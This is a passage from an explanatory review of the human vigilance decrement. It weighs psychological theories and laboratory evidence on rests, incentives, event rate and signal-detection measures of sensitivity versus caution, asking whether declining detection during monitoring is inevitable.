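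Arousal theory gives little support to the claim that the decline is universal. It attributes the decline to monotony, so people should be able to avoid it if their monitoring work is varied or eventful enough. Such work may be hard to arrange when the machine almost never fails, but that difficulty comes from the job rather than the observer.

### Mindlessness and mind-wandering

Later underload theories keep the idea that people have too little to do but drop the emphasis on sleepiness. In 1997, Ian Robertson and colleagues proposed that repetition leads people to respond automatically, without giving the task their full attention. They designed a test to encourage this "mindlessness" by reversing the usual instructions, so that participants press a key for every ordinary event and hold back for the rare signal. Robertson's group found that people who reported more everyday slips of attention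 did worse on the test.

Grier and colleagues compared this reversed task with a traditional one. They asked 64 students to act as factory inspectors for 50 minutes, looking at 20 images of parts a minute. One part in 20 was damaged. Half of the students pressed a key for damaged parts, while the other half pressed it for good parts and held back for damaged ones. The two groups gave almost identical workload ratings, near the upper end of the scale, and were equally distressed. If the reversed task made people mindless, the students doing it should have reported less workload and stress. Both groups also had more intrusive thoughts about their performance after the watch than before it. Detections fell in both groups, but less in the group doing the reversed task.

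The experiment is good evidence that people put effort into these tasks rather than doing them on autopilot, but weaker evidence that they stay engaged. The students rated their workload only once, at the end, so someone who tried hard for 20 minutes and then gave up could have produced the same score as someone who tried throughout. Students in both groups also finished the watch less engaged than a comparison sample, as underload theories predict. The card-sorting task that Grier and colleagues used as a low-workload comparison lasted only four minutes, so some of the students' distress may have come from the length of their session.

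The smaller decline in the reversed task is also hard to interpret. Students doing it failed to press the key for about 16% of the good parts, whereas students doing the traditional task wrongly rejected only 3%. Someone who often fails to press the key will "detect" some damaged parts by accident.

If repetition makes people mindless, and mindlessness causes the decline, then a less repetitive job should help. Grier and colleagues were therefore wrong to conclude that, if mindlessness were the cause, employers could do little short of full automation or punishing inattentive staff.

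Mind-wandering theory instead holds that observers start thinking about something else, and those thoughts compete with the task. The best evidence is that unrelated thoughts become more frequent as a watch goes on, while detections become less frequent. According to Guidetti and colleagues' comparison of the theories, resource depletion predicts that such thoughts should become rarer. These thoughts also take mental capacity, and a depleted observer should have less of it to spare.

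However, people's minds wander more during easy tasks than during difficult ones. If wandering alone caused the decrement, easy tasks should produce the largest declines, but in many experiments harder tasks produce larger ones. In *Performance, Hemodynamics, and Stress in a Two-Day Vigilance Task* (Smith, Helton and colleagues, 2021), people were less engaged on the second day than on the first but performed better. Smith and colleagues count this against mind-wandering theory, although practice may have made the task easy enough to do while thinking about something else.

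These theories predict a decline when the work is too repetitive or uninteresting to hold a person's attention. Like arousal theory, they don't imply that all monitoring leads to one. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites an experiment in which performance declined under low and high mental load but held steady in between. If that result were reliable, underload and overload could both cause a decrement, and designers could aim for a moderate load. But other researchers have not always been able to reproduce it.

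### Opportunity cost

In 2013, the psychologist Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that the feeling of mental effort reflects what a person gives up by continuing with a task. A security guard watching a screen could be daydreaming instead, which is pleasant and always possible. *Feeling the force* explains that a demanding task means giving up more than an easy one because it leaves less room for daydreaming on the side. If the reward for the task is fixed, the balance between the reward and what the guard gives up gets worse over time. The guard feels increasingly tired of the task, puts less effort into it and misses more signals.

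On this view, effort is "the conscious, experienced measurement of the costs" of continuing (Kurzban and colleagues, quoted in *When do we experience effort?*). The guard's fatigue is a reason to do something else, not a sign that a mental resource has run out. (Kurzban and colleagues treat tiredness from lack of sleep separately.) High workload ratings therefore can't prove resource theory right, because a task can feel like a strain without depleting anything.

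The main support for the model comes from experiments with rewards. Luna and colleagues cite one by Reteig and colleagues, in which an unexpected payment after an hour partly reversed the decline. In another, by Esterman and colleagues, the decline was smaller when participants could lose a large sum of money for an error. Hopstaken's participants became accurate again when good performance could shorten the session. This result fits the model particularly well because the chance to leave early directly reduced the burden of carrying on.

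A resource theorist can reply that people keep some resources in reserve and use them when the stakes rise. In support of this, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that rewards during a watch improve performance only briefly. But the opportunity-cost model would also predict a brief improvement if a small payment quickly lost its appeal. A better experiment would vary the size of the reward and keep offering it long enough to see whether performance held.

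The model is weakest at explaining why the balance gets worse. If the pay is the same and daydreaming is no more attractive, continuing should be as worthwhile after 30 minutes as it was after one. For the balance to change, the task must lose value or the alternatives must gain it. Boredom could do both, but unless researchers measure those changes separately from performance, "opportunity cost" is no more informative than "resources".

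It is also unclear why the wartime radar crews would have considered daydreaming more worthwhile than finding submarines. Perhaps the reason is that any given minute of watching was so unlikely to reveal one.

Curley and colleagues describe a related theory called compensatory control, which adds an "effort monitor". When performance drops below a person's goal, they either try harder or accept a lower standard to stay comfortable. A recent version also includes "microlapses", very brief rests from effort. The theory could explain why one person stays accurate but exhausted while another doing the same job is relaxed and makes mistakes.

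None of these ideas supports the claim that the decline is inevitable. If it happens because watching isn't worth the effort, it should be possible in principle to make watching worthwhile, though an employer may not be able to afford to.

### Resource-control theory

Thomson, Besner and Smilek tried to combine the resource and mind-wandering theories in 2015. They assume that a person's attentional resources stay the same throughout the watch and that the mind tends to wander. Executive control, the ability to keep thoughts and actions directed at a goal, holds attention on the task. As this control weakens with time, a growing share of the resources goes to unrelated thoughts. Performance suffers once the task receives less than it needs.

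If an observer has 100 units of attention, an easy task that needs 60 leaves 40, so the observer can daydream often without missing anything. A hard task that needs 90 leaves only 10, so even a little daydreaming can cause errors. This would explain why people daydream more during easy tasks but their performance can decline more during hard ones, a pattern that is hard to explain with mind-wandering theory alone.

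Luna and colleagues tested whether executive control and vigilance decline together. They reanalysed data from a 33-minute computer task done by 617 people, 589 of whom remained after exclusions. On most trials, participants reported which way an arrow was pointing while ignoring the arrows on either side. People are slower and less accurate when the surrounding arrows point the other way, and the size of that difference indicates how well their executive control is working. On a fifth of the trials, the central arrow was noticeably out of line, which was the signal to press a different key. On another fifth, participants had to stop a counter as quickly as possible.

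As the theory predicts, executive control weakened over the session and people missed more of the displaced arrows. Detections fell more steeply among people whose control weakened, but they also fell among those whose control did not. The correlation between the decline in control and the decline in detections was only −0.14, so one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. The results for the counter were inconsistent. In the main data, people whose control did not weaken slowed down slightly more, if anything, than those whose control did.

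The true link may be stronger than the measured correlation, because Luna and colleagues' measure of change in executive control was unreliable, and random error tends to hide real relationships. They also found the same pattern for missed signals in a separate dataset. But the results can't show that weaker control caused the misses, and the data contained no measure of mind-wandering, an essential step in the theory. The task was also much busier than most monitoring jobs, because participants had to respond about every four seconds.

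An experiment by Satterfield and colleagues is a bigger problem for the theory. They tired out some participants' executive control with an earlier task and found that these participants performed no differently over time on a vigilance task than the rest. If loss of control causes the decline, people who start with less control should do worse, unless the effect of the earlier task wore off too quickly to matter.

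Thomson and colleagues also need to explain why control weakens. They suggest that people adopt less effortful strategies as they learn how rare the signals are, but *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* calls this explanation somewhat abstract. If control weakens because people use it up, the theory becomes another resource theory, with executive control as the resource.

Of these theories, resource-control theory comes closest to supporting the claim that the decrement is inevitable, because in it, control weakens whenever people spend long enough on a task. But under the theory, mind-wandering is harmless when a task doesn't need full attention, so weaker control reduces performance only if the task is demanding enough.

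### Dynamic-allocation resource theory

Joshua Rubinstein developed his dynamic-allocation resource theory to explain why response speed changes differently across tasks. People miss more signals and respond more slowly over time in traditional vigilance experiments, but in tasks such as industrial inspection they respond faster even as their performance gets worse. A general loss of capacity or alertness should slow people down in both kinds of task.

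In three experiments, Rubinstein found that the difference depended most on how people had to respond, and not on whether they had to search the display for the signal or whether they or the computer set the pace. In many traditional tasks people respond only to signals, whereas inspectors usually have to judge every item. An inspector who wants to save effort can stop looking sooner and pass the item. Someone who responds only to signals can't do that, so a loss of interest is more likely to show up as late responses and misses.

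Rubinstein concluded that the attention system disengages in different ways from tasks that offer little reward. Supporters of this view also cite records from airport baggage screening. If this is right, an employer who looks only at speed could mistake a faster inspector for a better one. But the theory is very flexible, because both faster and slower responses can be signs of disengagement. Researchers therefore need to predict which they will see before running the experiment, and they need a way to measure reward other than by observing that people have stopped trying.

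The theory does not support the universal claim, since a task with a high enough payoff would give people no reason to disengage.

### How the theories' predictions differ

The table shows what each theory predicts when an employer or researcher changes the task. Some entries are inferences from the theory's mechanism, because its supporters have not always stated their predictions.

Experiments generally find a steeper decline when events come faster, but most of the theories can explain that, so changing the pace of events is a poor way to choose between them. Changing the pay or the variety of the work is a better test. If a large reward kept performance steady for hours, that would count against resource theory. If variety made the decline worse even when people found the work more interesting, that would count against the underload theories. Almost all the theories predict that breaks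 help, but for different reasons. Resource theory predicts that a dull break will work as well as an interesting one if it is equally restful, whereas arousal theory predicts that the interesting break will work better.

| Theory | Events come faster | A break | Higher pay | More varied task | Person sets the pace | Supports the universal claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource theory | Steeper decline | Recovery that depends on the length of the rest | Brief improvement at most | Same or steeper decline if variety adds work | Smaller decline if the person slows down | Only if all monitoring uses capacity faster than people restore it |
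| Arousal theory | Unclear: more stimulation but also more repetition | Recovery, especially if the break is stimulating | Improvement while the reward is exciting | Smaller decline | Smaller decline if control keeps the person alert | Only if all monitoring is monotonous |
| Mindlessness and mind-wandering | Same or steeper decline | Some recovery, because the break interrupts the routine | Smaller decline | Smaller decline | Smaller decline if the person becomes more engaged | Only if no monitoring job can hold attention |
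| Opportunity cost | Steeper decline, because there is less room to daydream | Recovery if the person can do something more appealing | Smaller decline while the reward lasts | Smaller decline if the task is more interesting | Smaller decline if the person can fit in other thoughts | No |
| Resource-control theory | Steeper decline, because the task needs more attention | Recovery if executive control returns | Smaller decline if pay strengthens control | Smaller decline if variety helps hold attention | Smaller decline if the person slows down when distracted | Partly: control always weakens, but performance need not |
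| Dynamic allocation | Steeper decline if the extra work brings no extra payoff | Unclear | Smaller decline | Smaller decline only if the task becomes more rewarding | Little change in whether responses speed up or slow down | No |

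## Laboratory experiments that change the watching task

Researchers can test the conditional claim by changing one feature of a watching task and keeping the rest the same. Some experiments change the task itself, for example by making events come faster, while others add a rest, a warning or a payment.

A change to the task can help observers detect more signals without removing the decline. Suppose they detect 85% of signals at the start of a watch and 70% at the end. If a bonus raises these figures to 95% and 80%, detection still falls by 15 points. If a rest keeps them at 85% throughout, the decline is gone. Either result might satisfy an employer, but only the second counts against the claim that the decrement is inevitable.

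### Event rate and memory

By 1970, researchers had contradictory results on whether observers lose sensitivity during a watch. *The vigilance decrement* cites a review from that year that listed more than ten experiments in which sensitivity held steady. Sensitivity fell in about half a dozen others, which used a clock hand that moved continuously and occasionally paused.

The taxonomy that Parasuraman and D. R. Davies proposed in 1977, and that Hancock and colleagues later reviewed, could explain the conflict. It classifies tasks by event rate and type of comparison. An event rate counts as high from about 24 events a minute. Successive tasks rely on memory. Mackworth's clock test is successive because observers had to remember how far the pointer usually moved. Simultaneous tasks don't rely on memory, as when two lights appear together and the observer reports whether one is brighter.

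When Parasuraman and Davies sorted published experiments in this way, they found that sensitivity fell only in successive tasks with a high event rate, and not in all of those. It did not seem to matter whether people were watching or listening, or whether they monitored one source or several.

See describes an experiment by Lanzetta and colleagues that shows how similar the two kinds of task can look. Observers saw pairs of bars on a screen. In the simultaneous task, the signal was one bar being taller, which observers could detect by comparing it with the other. In the successive task, the signal was both bars being taller than usual, so observers had to remember the usual height. Detections in the simultaneous task did not drop until events reached 48 a minute, while detections in the successive task dropped at 24. But these figures show how hard the tasks were overall, not how quickly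 people got worse during the watch.

Parasuraman tested the decline itself in two experiments published in 1979. In one, people listened for 45 minutes to sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. In the simultaneous version, each sound was a burst of noise, and a signal was a burst with a tone hidden in it. In the successive version, each sound was a tone, and a signal was a slightly louder tone. About one sound in 15 was a signal at either speed, so rarer signals could not explain any difference between the speeds. Listeners rated their confidence after every sound, which helped Parasuraman separate their sensitivity from their caution.

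Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, but sensitivity fell only in the successive task at the fast rate. In the other three conditions, listeners had only become more cautious.

The two tasks differed in more than their demands on memory, since only one involved finding a tone in noise. Parasuraman's other experiment dealt with this by using the same pair of flashing lights for three tasks. One group watched for both lights to dim slightly, another for just one to dim, and a third for a small circle to appear in one of them. Hits fell in all three tasks, but sensitivity fell only in the first, where people had to remember the lights' usual brightness.

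These results support the conditional claim for sensitivity but are less encouraging about missed signals. Slowing an inspection line, or putting a reference image beside each item, might preserve inspectors' ability to recognise a fault, but they could still report fewer faults as the shift went on.

Slowing events down can also lead observers to respond late to signals they would otherwise miss. In *Missed signals and the vigilance decrement*, detections fell substantially when events came quickly. When events came slowly, observers kept detecting most of the signals but took longer and longer to respond. That is an improvement for an inspector with time to spare, but perhaps not for an air traffic controller.

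### A wider range of tasks

In 1995, Judi See and three colleagues published a meta-analysis of 42 studies from 1980 to 1992. The studies contained 138 conditions in which researchers had measured sensitivity. For each one, See and colleagues calculated where possible:

effect size = (sensitivity in the first period − sensitivity in the last period) / √(mean square error for time)

The denominator reflects how much people's scores varied between periods, apart from the general trend. If d′ fell from 2.5 to 2.2 and this variation was 0.4, the effect size would be 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. A fall of only 0.15 would give the same effect size if the variation were 0.2. Like partial eta squared, this measure therefore shows how consistent a loss is rather than how large it is.

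The mean effect size was 0.73 and the median was 0.55. A few very large losses, including one near 5, pulled the mean upwards. Most conditions showed some loss of sensitivity, but some showed no loss or a gain. Chance would produce a few such exceptions even if every task caused a small loss, so they don't prove that certain tasks avoid it.

The differences between types of task are more informative. See and colleagues separated sensory tasks, in which the signal is a physical change such as a brighter light, from cognitive tasks, which use letters, digits or other symbols. In one cognitive task, people watched for a zero among blurred digits. The effect of event rate depended on both this distinction and the type of comparison (a three-way interaction). The table shows how the predicted loss of sensitivity changed as events became more frequent.

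| | Sensory task | Cognitive task |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Modest decrease | Increase from near zero to about 0.5 |
| Successive | Increase from near zero to about 1.0 | Modest decrease |

Parasuraman's experiments used tones and lights, and his finding about fast successive tasks still fits the sensory column. But in their meta-analysis, See and colleagues also found losses of sensitivity in many tasks that his taxonomy had treated as safe, including fast simultaneous tasks with symbols. They concluded that such losses were much more common than researchers had believed.

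That conclusion may be too strong. Some apparent losses could be artefacts of how researchers calculate sensitivity when false alarms are rare. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline to caution instead in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. The interaction also comes from comparing studies that may have differed in ways See and colleagues did not record. It is hard to see why faster events should reduce the loss in two of the four kinds of task. The near-zero losses at slow event rates are easier to explain, and they suggest that a slower pace protects sensitivity in at least some work.

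A more recent experiment found no difference between successive and simultaneous tasks. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (2018), Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues had 57 students play the part of air traffic controllers for 40 minutes. Every two seconds, two small letters appeared far apart on a screen. Each was a p or a d, in red or blue, and one pair in 30 was a signal. In the simultaneous task, students pressed a key if the letters differed in shape or colour. In the successive task, they had to remember that the signal was a red p with a blue d. The researchers first adjusted how long the letters stayed on screen, usually to about half a second, so that everyone began at a similar level.

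Students in both groups missed more signals as time went on, and their declines were practically identical. Many earlier studies counted late responses as misses. When Gartenberg and colleagues did the same, using a limit of 1.5 seconds, the students doing the successive task scored lower overall but still did not decline any faster. (The paper's abstract describes this as a difference in the size of the decrement, but the analysis showed no such difference.) Remembering a standard takes time, so a deadline can make the demand on memory look more damaging than it is.

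Eye-tracking showed one way the misses arose. As the watch went on, students took longer to look from one letter to the other and more often failed to look at both. Showing the letters for longer might have prevented some misses, but Gartenberg and colleagues did not test this. They also used only one event rate, so their results are not evidence against the idea that a slower pace would have helped.

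### Signals that are rare or easy to miss

How often signals appear affects how readily people report them. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained a larger disk, depending on the condition. People's sensitivity did not change over time, but they became more cautious about reporting a larger disk, especially when larger disks were rare.

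One explanation for the decline is that observers at first expect too many signals. Craig analysed 30 studies and found that people initially report more signals than there are, then report fewer, so that their reports come closer to the true number. If this explanation is right, part of the decline is a correction to their expectations, not a failure of attention. Performance should then decline less in observers who know the true signal rate from the start.

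An employer can also add artificial signals, so that operators have more to report than the real ones. In an experiment by Mackie and colleagues, described by See, sonar operators stood simulated four-hour watches on four consecutive nights. The researchers inserted four artificial targets an hour that looked exactly like real ones. These operators showed no decrement, while a control group got worse between the first hour and the fourth. In a separate experiment, even one artificial target an hour made operators detect targets faster.

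This is one of the better cases against the claim that the decrement is inevitable. The watch was long, the signals were realistic and nothing suggests that operators stopped monitoring. But a similar method had no statistically significant effect when Donald tried it with 73 people watching a 90-minute security video. Donald's signals were actions by people in the video, which are harder to fake convincingly than a sonar target.

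Making signals more noticeable also helps. Warm, Loeb and Alluisi found in 1970 that people detected fewer than 25% of signals lasting half a second but almost all of those lasting four seconds or more. This is a difference in the overall detection rate. Corcoran and colleagues changed the decline itself by making sounds abruptly louder halfway through a watch, after which detections rose for the rest of the session instead of falling as usual. After reviewing the evidence in 1971, Donald Broadbent concluded that detections do not decline at all if signals stay in place until someone notices them.

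A designer may therefore be able to prevent misses by keeping a warning on the screen, if the machine can recognise the problem. The operator may still take longer to notice it.

The number of things to watch also matters. *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, a US Federal Aviation Administration experiment with a simulated radar display, found no decline at its two lighter loads. With 16 targets, people became slower to detect signals over time, mainly because very slow responses became more common. If boredom caused the decline, we would expect a larger decline with fewer targets.

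### Rests and interruptions

Mackworth found that a half-hour rest or a telephone call could restore detection, and later experiments tried shorter breaks. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) reports 14 experiments on about 600 National Guard trainees at a US Army base. The trainees sat in soundproof booths and watched a ring of 20 red lamps that lit up in turn, at 240 flashes a minute. The signal was a lamp that failed to light.

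In one of these experiments, Bergum and Lehr had 40 trainees watch for three half-hour periods. Half worked without stopping, and their detections fell markedly after the first period. The others left the booth for ten minutes between periods, and their detections stayed high and almost constant. The pattern was the same with 24 signals an hour as with 6.

The evidence is limited because Bergum and Lehr tested whether the rested trainees did better overall, not whether their performance declined, and they did not report false alarms. In their final experiment, they combined rests, supervision and working in pairs in four ways during a two-and-a-half-hour session. All four groups detected most of the signals, but there was still a small, statistically significant decline. A rest also ends one watch and begins another, so good performance over three half-hours separated by rests is useful to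 an employer but is weak evidence that people could watch for 90 minutes without stopping.

Very short interruptions can also help. In 1958, Jenkins had people watch a version of Mackworth's clock while also responding to flashes of light. Without interruptions, they missed more double jumps and responded more slowly to the flashes as the session went on. Interruptions of 30 seconds every five minutes, which took up about a tenth of the session, markedly reduced both problems but did not eliminate them.

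Ariga and Lleras, psychologists at the University of Illinois, proposed in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* (2011) that people need a change of goal more than rest. They suggested that the goal of a task fades from awareness, much as an unchanging object can when we stare at it, and that briefly doing something else brings it back. They asked people to remember some digits while doing a visual vigilance task. Performance declined steeply among those who had to recall the digits only at the end.

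*Give Me a Break* (University of Illinois, 2011) describes an experiment that lasted about an hour and involved 84 people in four groups. Only the group that switched briefly from the main task to a memory test, twice, showed no decline. If this result were reliable, it would seriously challenge resource theory, because a brief memory test gives the mind little rest.

But the result may not be reliable. Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, tested 498 people using brief task switches and cues that had nothing to do with the task but might jolt people out of a mindless state. Sensitivity fell and responses slowed to the same extent in every group, including those without switches or cues. This experiment deserves more weight because its groups were much larger than Ariga and Lleras's, which averaged 21 people. Switching may still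 help in some cases, but employers should not rely on a momentary switch to keep people alert.

In *Rest is best* (2015), Helton and Russell compared longer switches with rest. The 521 students watched for small ovals that appeared slightly further than usual from the centre of a screen. After about three and a half minutes, they either rested for 1.76 minutes, carried on or did one of three other tasks. The table shows their sensitivity just before and after this interval on the A′ scale, which runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect discrimination).

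| Activity during the interval | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Resting | 0.860 | 0.913 |
| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882 |
| Watching for a particular letter | 0.867 | 0.871 |
| Remembering positions | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Carrying on with the same task | 0.874 | 0.831 |

Resource theory predicts roughly this order. A rest should help most, and another task should help more if it draws on different mental resources from the main one. Helton and Russell had named two of the 120 possible orders as acceptable in advance, so the chance of matching one by luck was 1 in 60. But only the improvement after a rest and the decline among students who carried on were statistically significant, so the order of the three tasks in between could easily change in another sample. The opportunity-cost model also predicts that a rest will help.

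Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki, in *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering* (2025), found less of an advantage for rest. They gave 45 students a half-hour task in which they pressed a key for every digit except 3. Halfway through, some rested by watching a three-minute film of a landscape, some switched to a demanding colour-naming task and some carried on. Accuracy fell significantly only among those who carried on. The difference between carrying on and switching was statistically significant, but the difference between carrying on and resting was not. With only 13 to 17 students in each group, the study can't show that switching is better than resting.

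Students also reported more mind-wandering as the session went on, with or without a break. If mind-wandering alone caused the decline, a break that preserved accuracy should have reduced mind-wandering too.

### Feedback, supervision and payment

Feedback helped Mackworth's observers, but later results are mixed. In an air traffic control simulation by Hitchcock and colleagues, described by See, feedback increased detections over 40 minutes and slowed the decline but did not eliminate it. Bergum and Lehr gave some trainees a green light when they caught a signal and a red one when they missed it. These trainees did slightly better than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant, and their performance still declined. With 20 people in each group and only 12 signals in the hour, the experiment could have missed a useful effect.

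In a three-hour experiment, some observers listened to a local radio station continuously. For others, the radio went off when they missed a signal and came back on when they detected one. According to See, both groups did better than observers without a radio, but only the second group showed no decline. Tying the radio to performance told observers whether they were detecting signals and gave them a reason to keep trying, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. Observers might also have kept their radios on by pressing the key more often, which See's account can't rule out because it doesn't mention false alarms.

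Feedback may work mainly by motivating people. According to See, even false feedback can improve performance, which would be surprising if feedback only taught people what a signal looked like. In real monitoring, an employer seldom knows straight away that someone has missed a signal, so accurate feedback may be possible only for artificial signals.

Bergum and Lehr told 20 trainees that a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant would drop in during a watch of two and a quarter hours. Each trainee had about four visits, and the visitor pointed out any missed signals. Supervised trainees did better than unsupervised ones throughout, but both groups got worse as the watch went on.

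Payment had an even weaker effect in the same series of experiments. Bergum and Lehr offered 20 trainees 20 cents for every signal they detected and took away 20 cents for every miss, so they could earn up to $2.40 in an hour. The trainees did better than an unpaid group only for the first 20 minutes. In a later session without payment, they did worse than trainees who had never been paid. An employer who introduces a bonus and then withdraws it may end up with less attentive staff.

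The experiments by Reteig, Esterman and Hopstaken were more favourable to incentives, so the 1963 result with a small payment is not conclusive. The form of the incentive also matters. In one of See's experiments, people watched for small changes in the length of a line and earned points under different rules. When the rules penalised misses much more than false alarms, people reported more signals but also made more false alarms. This kind of incentive can counteract growing caution, but an increase in hits is not evidence that people are watching more closely.

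People's performance can recover late in a watch if they know when it will end. Bergum and Lehr told 20 trainees how long they would be watching and let them use a clock or wristwatch. The trainees' detections rose by 18% between the fourth and final periods of the watch, while a control group's did not change. Like Hopstaken's participants, the trainees must have had some capacity left. But they did no better than the control group over the whole session, so knowing the end time at best shifted their effort toward the end.

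### Reliable warnings and a second observer

In the air traffic experiment with a recorded voice, only perfectly reliable warnings prevented a decline, and the observers who received them could rest between warnings. If the machine can miss a signal, the person also has to watch between warnings, and the vigilance decrement returns.

Adding a second person can also keep detection high, even if each person's own performance still declines. Bergum and Lehr found that pairs of trainees who could tell each other about signals kept detection high for 90 minutes. When pairs could talk about anything except the signals, their individual scores fell much like those of people working alone.

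The arithmetic explains part of the difference. Suppose each of two people independently detects 80% of signals at the start and 70% later. Together they will catch 96% at the start and 91% later, so a decline of 10 points for each person becomes 5 points for the pair. An employer may care more about the 91% than about either person's decline. But the pair will also produce more false alarms if either person can raise one, and the employer has to pay two people instead of one.

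### From the laboratory to real jobs

The controlled experiments are strong evidence that design has a considerable influence on the decrement. Similar people doing similar tasks declined by different amounts when researchers changed the pace of events, the visibility of signals or the timing of rests. The claim that the decrement is inevitable is harder to refute, because many of the successful changes removed part of what makes monitoring difficult. Rests break up the watch, lasting signals are hard to miss, and perfect warnings remove the need to search. The sonar and radio experiments are stronger evidence against inevitability, since people kept watching for hours. But both depended on giving observers something to respond to, or some consequence for responding, that many monitoring jobs lack.

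It is less clear how large these effects would be at work. Helton and Russell's students finished the whole task in about seven minutes, and 18% of the ovals were signals, whereas a power station operator may wait months for a serious fault. Students who take part for course credit have little reason to care about a missed oval, which could exaggerate the decline. But a short experiment can't reproduce the effect of doing the same uneventful job for years, and a rest that works once may be less effective as part of a daily routine.

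More realistic material does not necessarily eliminate the vigilance decrement. In experiments described by See, Head and Helton replaced simple shapes with varied photographs of forests and cities. People still detected fewer targets and responded more slowly over time.

Professional experience doesn't fully protect people either. Donald and Donald asked 42 working CCTV operators to watch 90 minutes of video from diamond-processing plants. About 23% lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third. Operators drifted away from the task and came back to it, rather than declining smoothly as an average curve suggests. These figures describe the operators' concentration, not how many incidents they missed.

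A review of industrial inspection cited by See found that the effects of defect rate, defect type and product complexity carried over well from the laboratory to factories. That is a reason to take the direction of the laboratory results seriously when designing a job, but an employer would have to measure the size of the benefit on the actual work, with trained staff and over full shifts.

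## Whether observers lose sensitivity or become more cautious

Observers who catch fewer signals late in a watch may have become less able to tell signals from non-signals, which is a loss of sensitivity, or more cautious about reporting a signal. Caution may be a sensible response to learning that signals are rare, and an employer may be able to reverse it by changing the instructions or the incentives. The more of the decrement that comes from caution, the weaker the case that the decrement is inevitable.

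Suppose 5 of every 100 events are signals, and an observer has a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion. The observer catches about 4 of the 5 signals but also raises about 15 false alarms. If the observer then becomes strict enough to make only 5 reports, about half of them are hits. The hit rate falls from 84% to 52%, but total errors fall from 16 to about 5.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what each error costs. In signal detection theory, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is:

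best c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)]/d′

Here p is the share of events that are signals. If both errors are equally bad, the best criterion is about 1.5, which is even stricter than the one the observer adopted. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is 0, and the observer should not have changed it. Missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless bag, so a screener who makes fewer errors overall may still be doing the job badly.

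### The conflict of 1963

Two of the first studies to apply signal detection theory to vigilance reached opposite conclusions. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more cautious but did not lose sensitivity. The observers' hit rate had not fallen, however, so there was no decrement to explain. Broadbent and Gregory's 1965 experiments were more informative. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and observers said whether each flash was brighter than usual and whether they were sure. These confidence ratings show how an observer performs at several thresholds, so they measure sensitivity better than a single hit rate and false alarm rate. Broadbent and Gregory again found no fall in sensitivity (d′).

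Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor asked observers to detect brief pauses in a steadily moving clock hand. Sensitivity fell, even when observers knew how the signals were distributed. It also fell in a forced-choice version, where observers had to choose between alternatives and so could not become reluctant to report.

Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity falls only in tasks that require difficult sensory adjustments. *The vigilance decrement* calls this highly unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor found a loss in both easy and hard versions of their task, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were of moderate difficulty. But a task can be difficult without straining the eyes, and Teichner found the largest losses in tasks that kept the eyes moving. Jane Mackworth later found that sensitivity fell with a clock whose hand swept but not with one whose hand jumped, which also fits Broadbent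 and Gregory's explanation.

According to the review, Mackworth and Taylor's observers responded every five seconds, while those in Broadbent and Gregory's first study responded about once a minute or less. Response rate can't be the whole explanation, because observers in the 1965 experiments responded every 3.5 seconds without losing sensitivity.

In 1977 John Swets, who had helped to develop signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 further applications of the theory, roughly half of them industrial. Observers consistently became more cautious about reporting signals, and this often accounted for the whole fall in hits. Where sensitivity did fall significantly, it fell by about 20%. A later meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that observers lost sensitivity in many more tasks.

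### Probability matching

Observers may become stricter because of probability matching, in which people cut their reports back towards the true number of signals. Craig found that the ratio of reports to signals fell towards 1 during the watch. In the example above, it falls from about 4 to 1.

In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek, who proposed resource-control theory, used Craig's work to argue that the decrement may be a change of criterion. Fraulini, Gabriella Hancock and colleagues (2017) reply in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* that Craig regarded probability matching as a by-product of poor training, not a typical feature of vigilance. If Craig was right, better training should reduce the decline, which supports the claim that the decrement is conditional.

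However, better training might not help observers catch more signals. An observer who knew from the start that only 5% of events were signals might begin with a hit rate of 52% and stay there. The decrement would be gone, but the observer would still miss almost half the signals.

### How a lack of false alarms can imitate lost sensitivity

Thomson and colleagues also argued that the usual measures of sensitivity are unreliable in modern vigilance tasks, which are often so short or easy that people make almost no false alarms. When observers become more cautious, both hits and false alarms should fall. But if there were hardly any false alarms to begin with, only the hits appear to fall, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

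Suppose an observer's true d′ stays at 3 while the criterion rises from 1.0 to 1.5. The formulas for d′ and c can be rearranged to give the hit and false alarm rates:

z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

The hit rate falls from 69% to 50%, and the false alarm rate falls from 0.6% to 0.1%. If each block of the watch contains 100 non-signals, the observer has about a 54% chance of raising no false alarms in the first block and about an 87% chance in the second.

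A researcher can't put a false alarm rate of zero into the formula, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common solution, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of non-signals. The rate becomes 0.5/101, or about 0.5%, in both blocks, and its z value is −2.58. (The correction also applies to hits, but makes little difference here if there are plenty of signals.)

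| | True d′ | Estimated d′ | True c | Estimated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 3.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second block | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The observer's sensitivity seems to have fallen by about a sixth, although it has not fallen at all. The estimated criterion also rises by only half as much as the true one. This supports Fraulini and colleagues' argument against Thomson's group that a lack of false alarms distorts measures of caution as well as measures of sensitivity.

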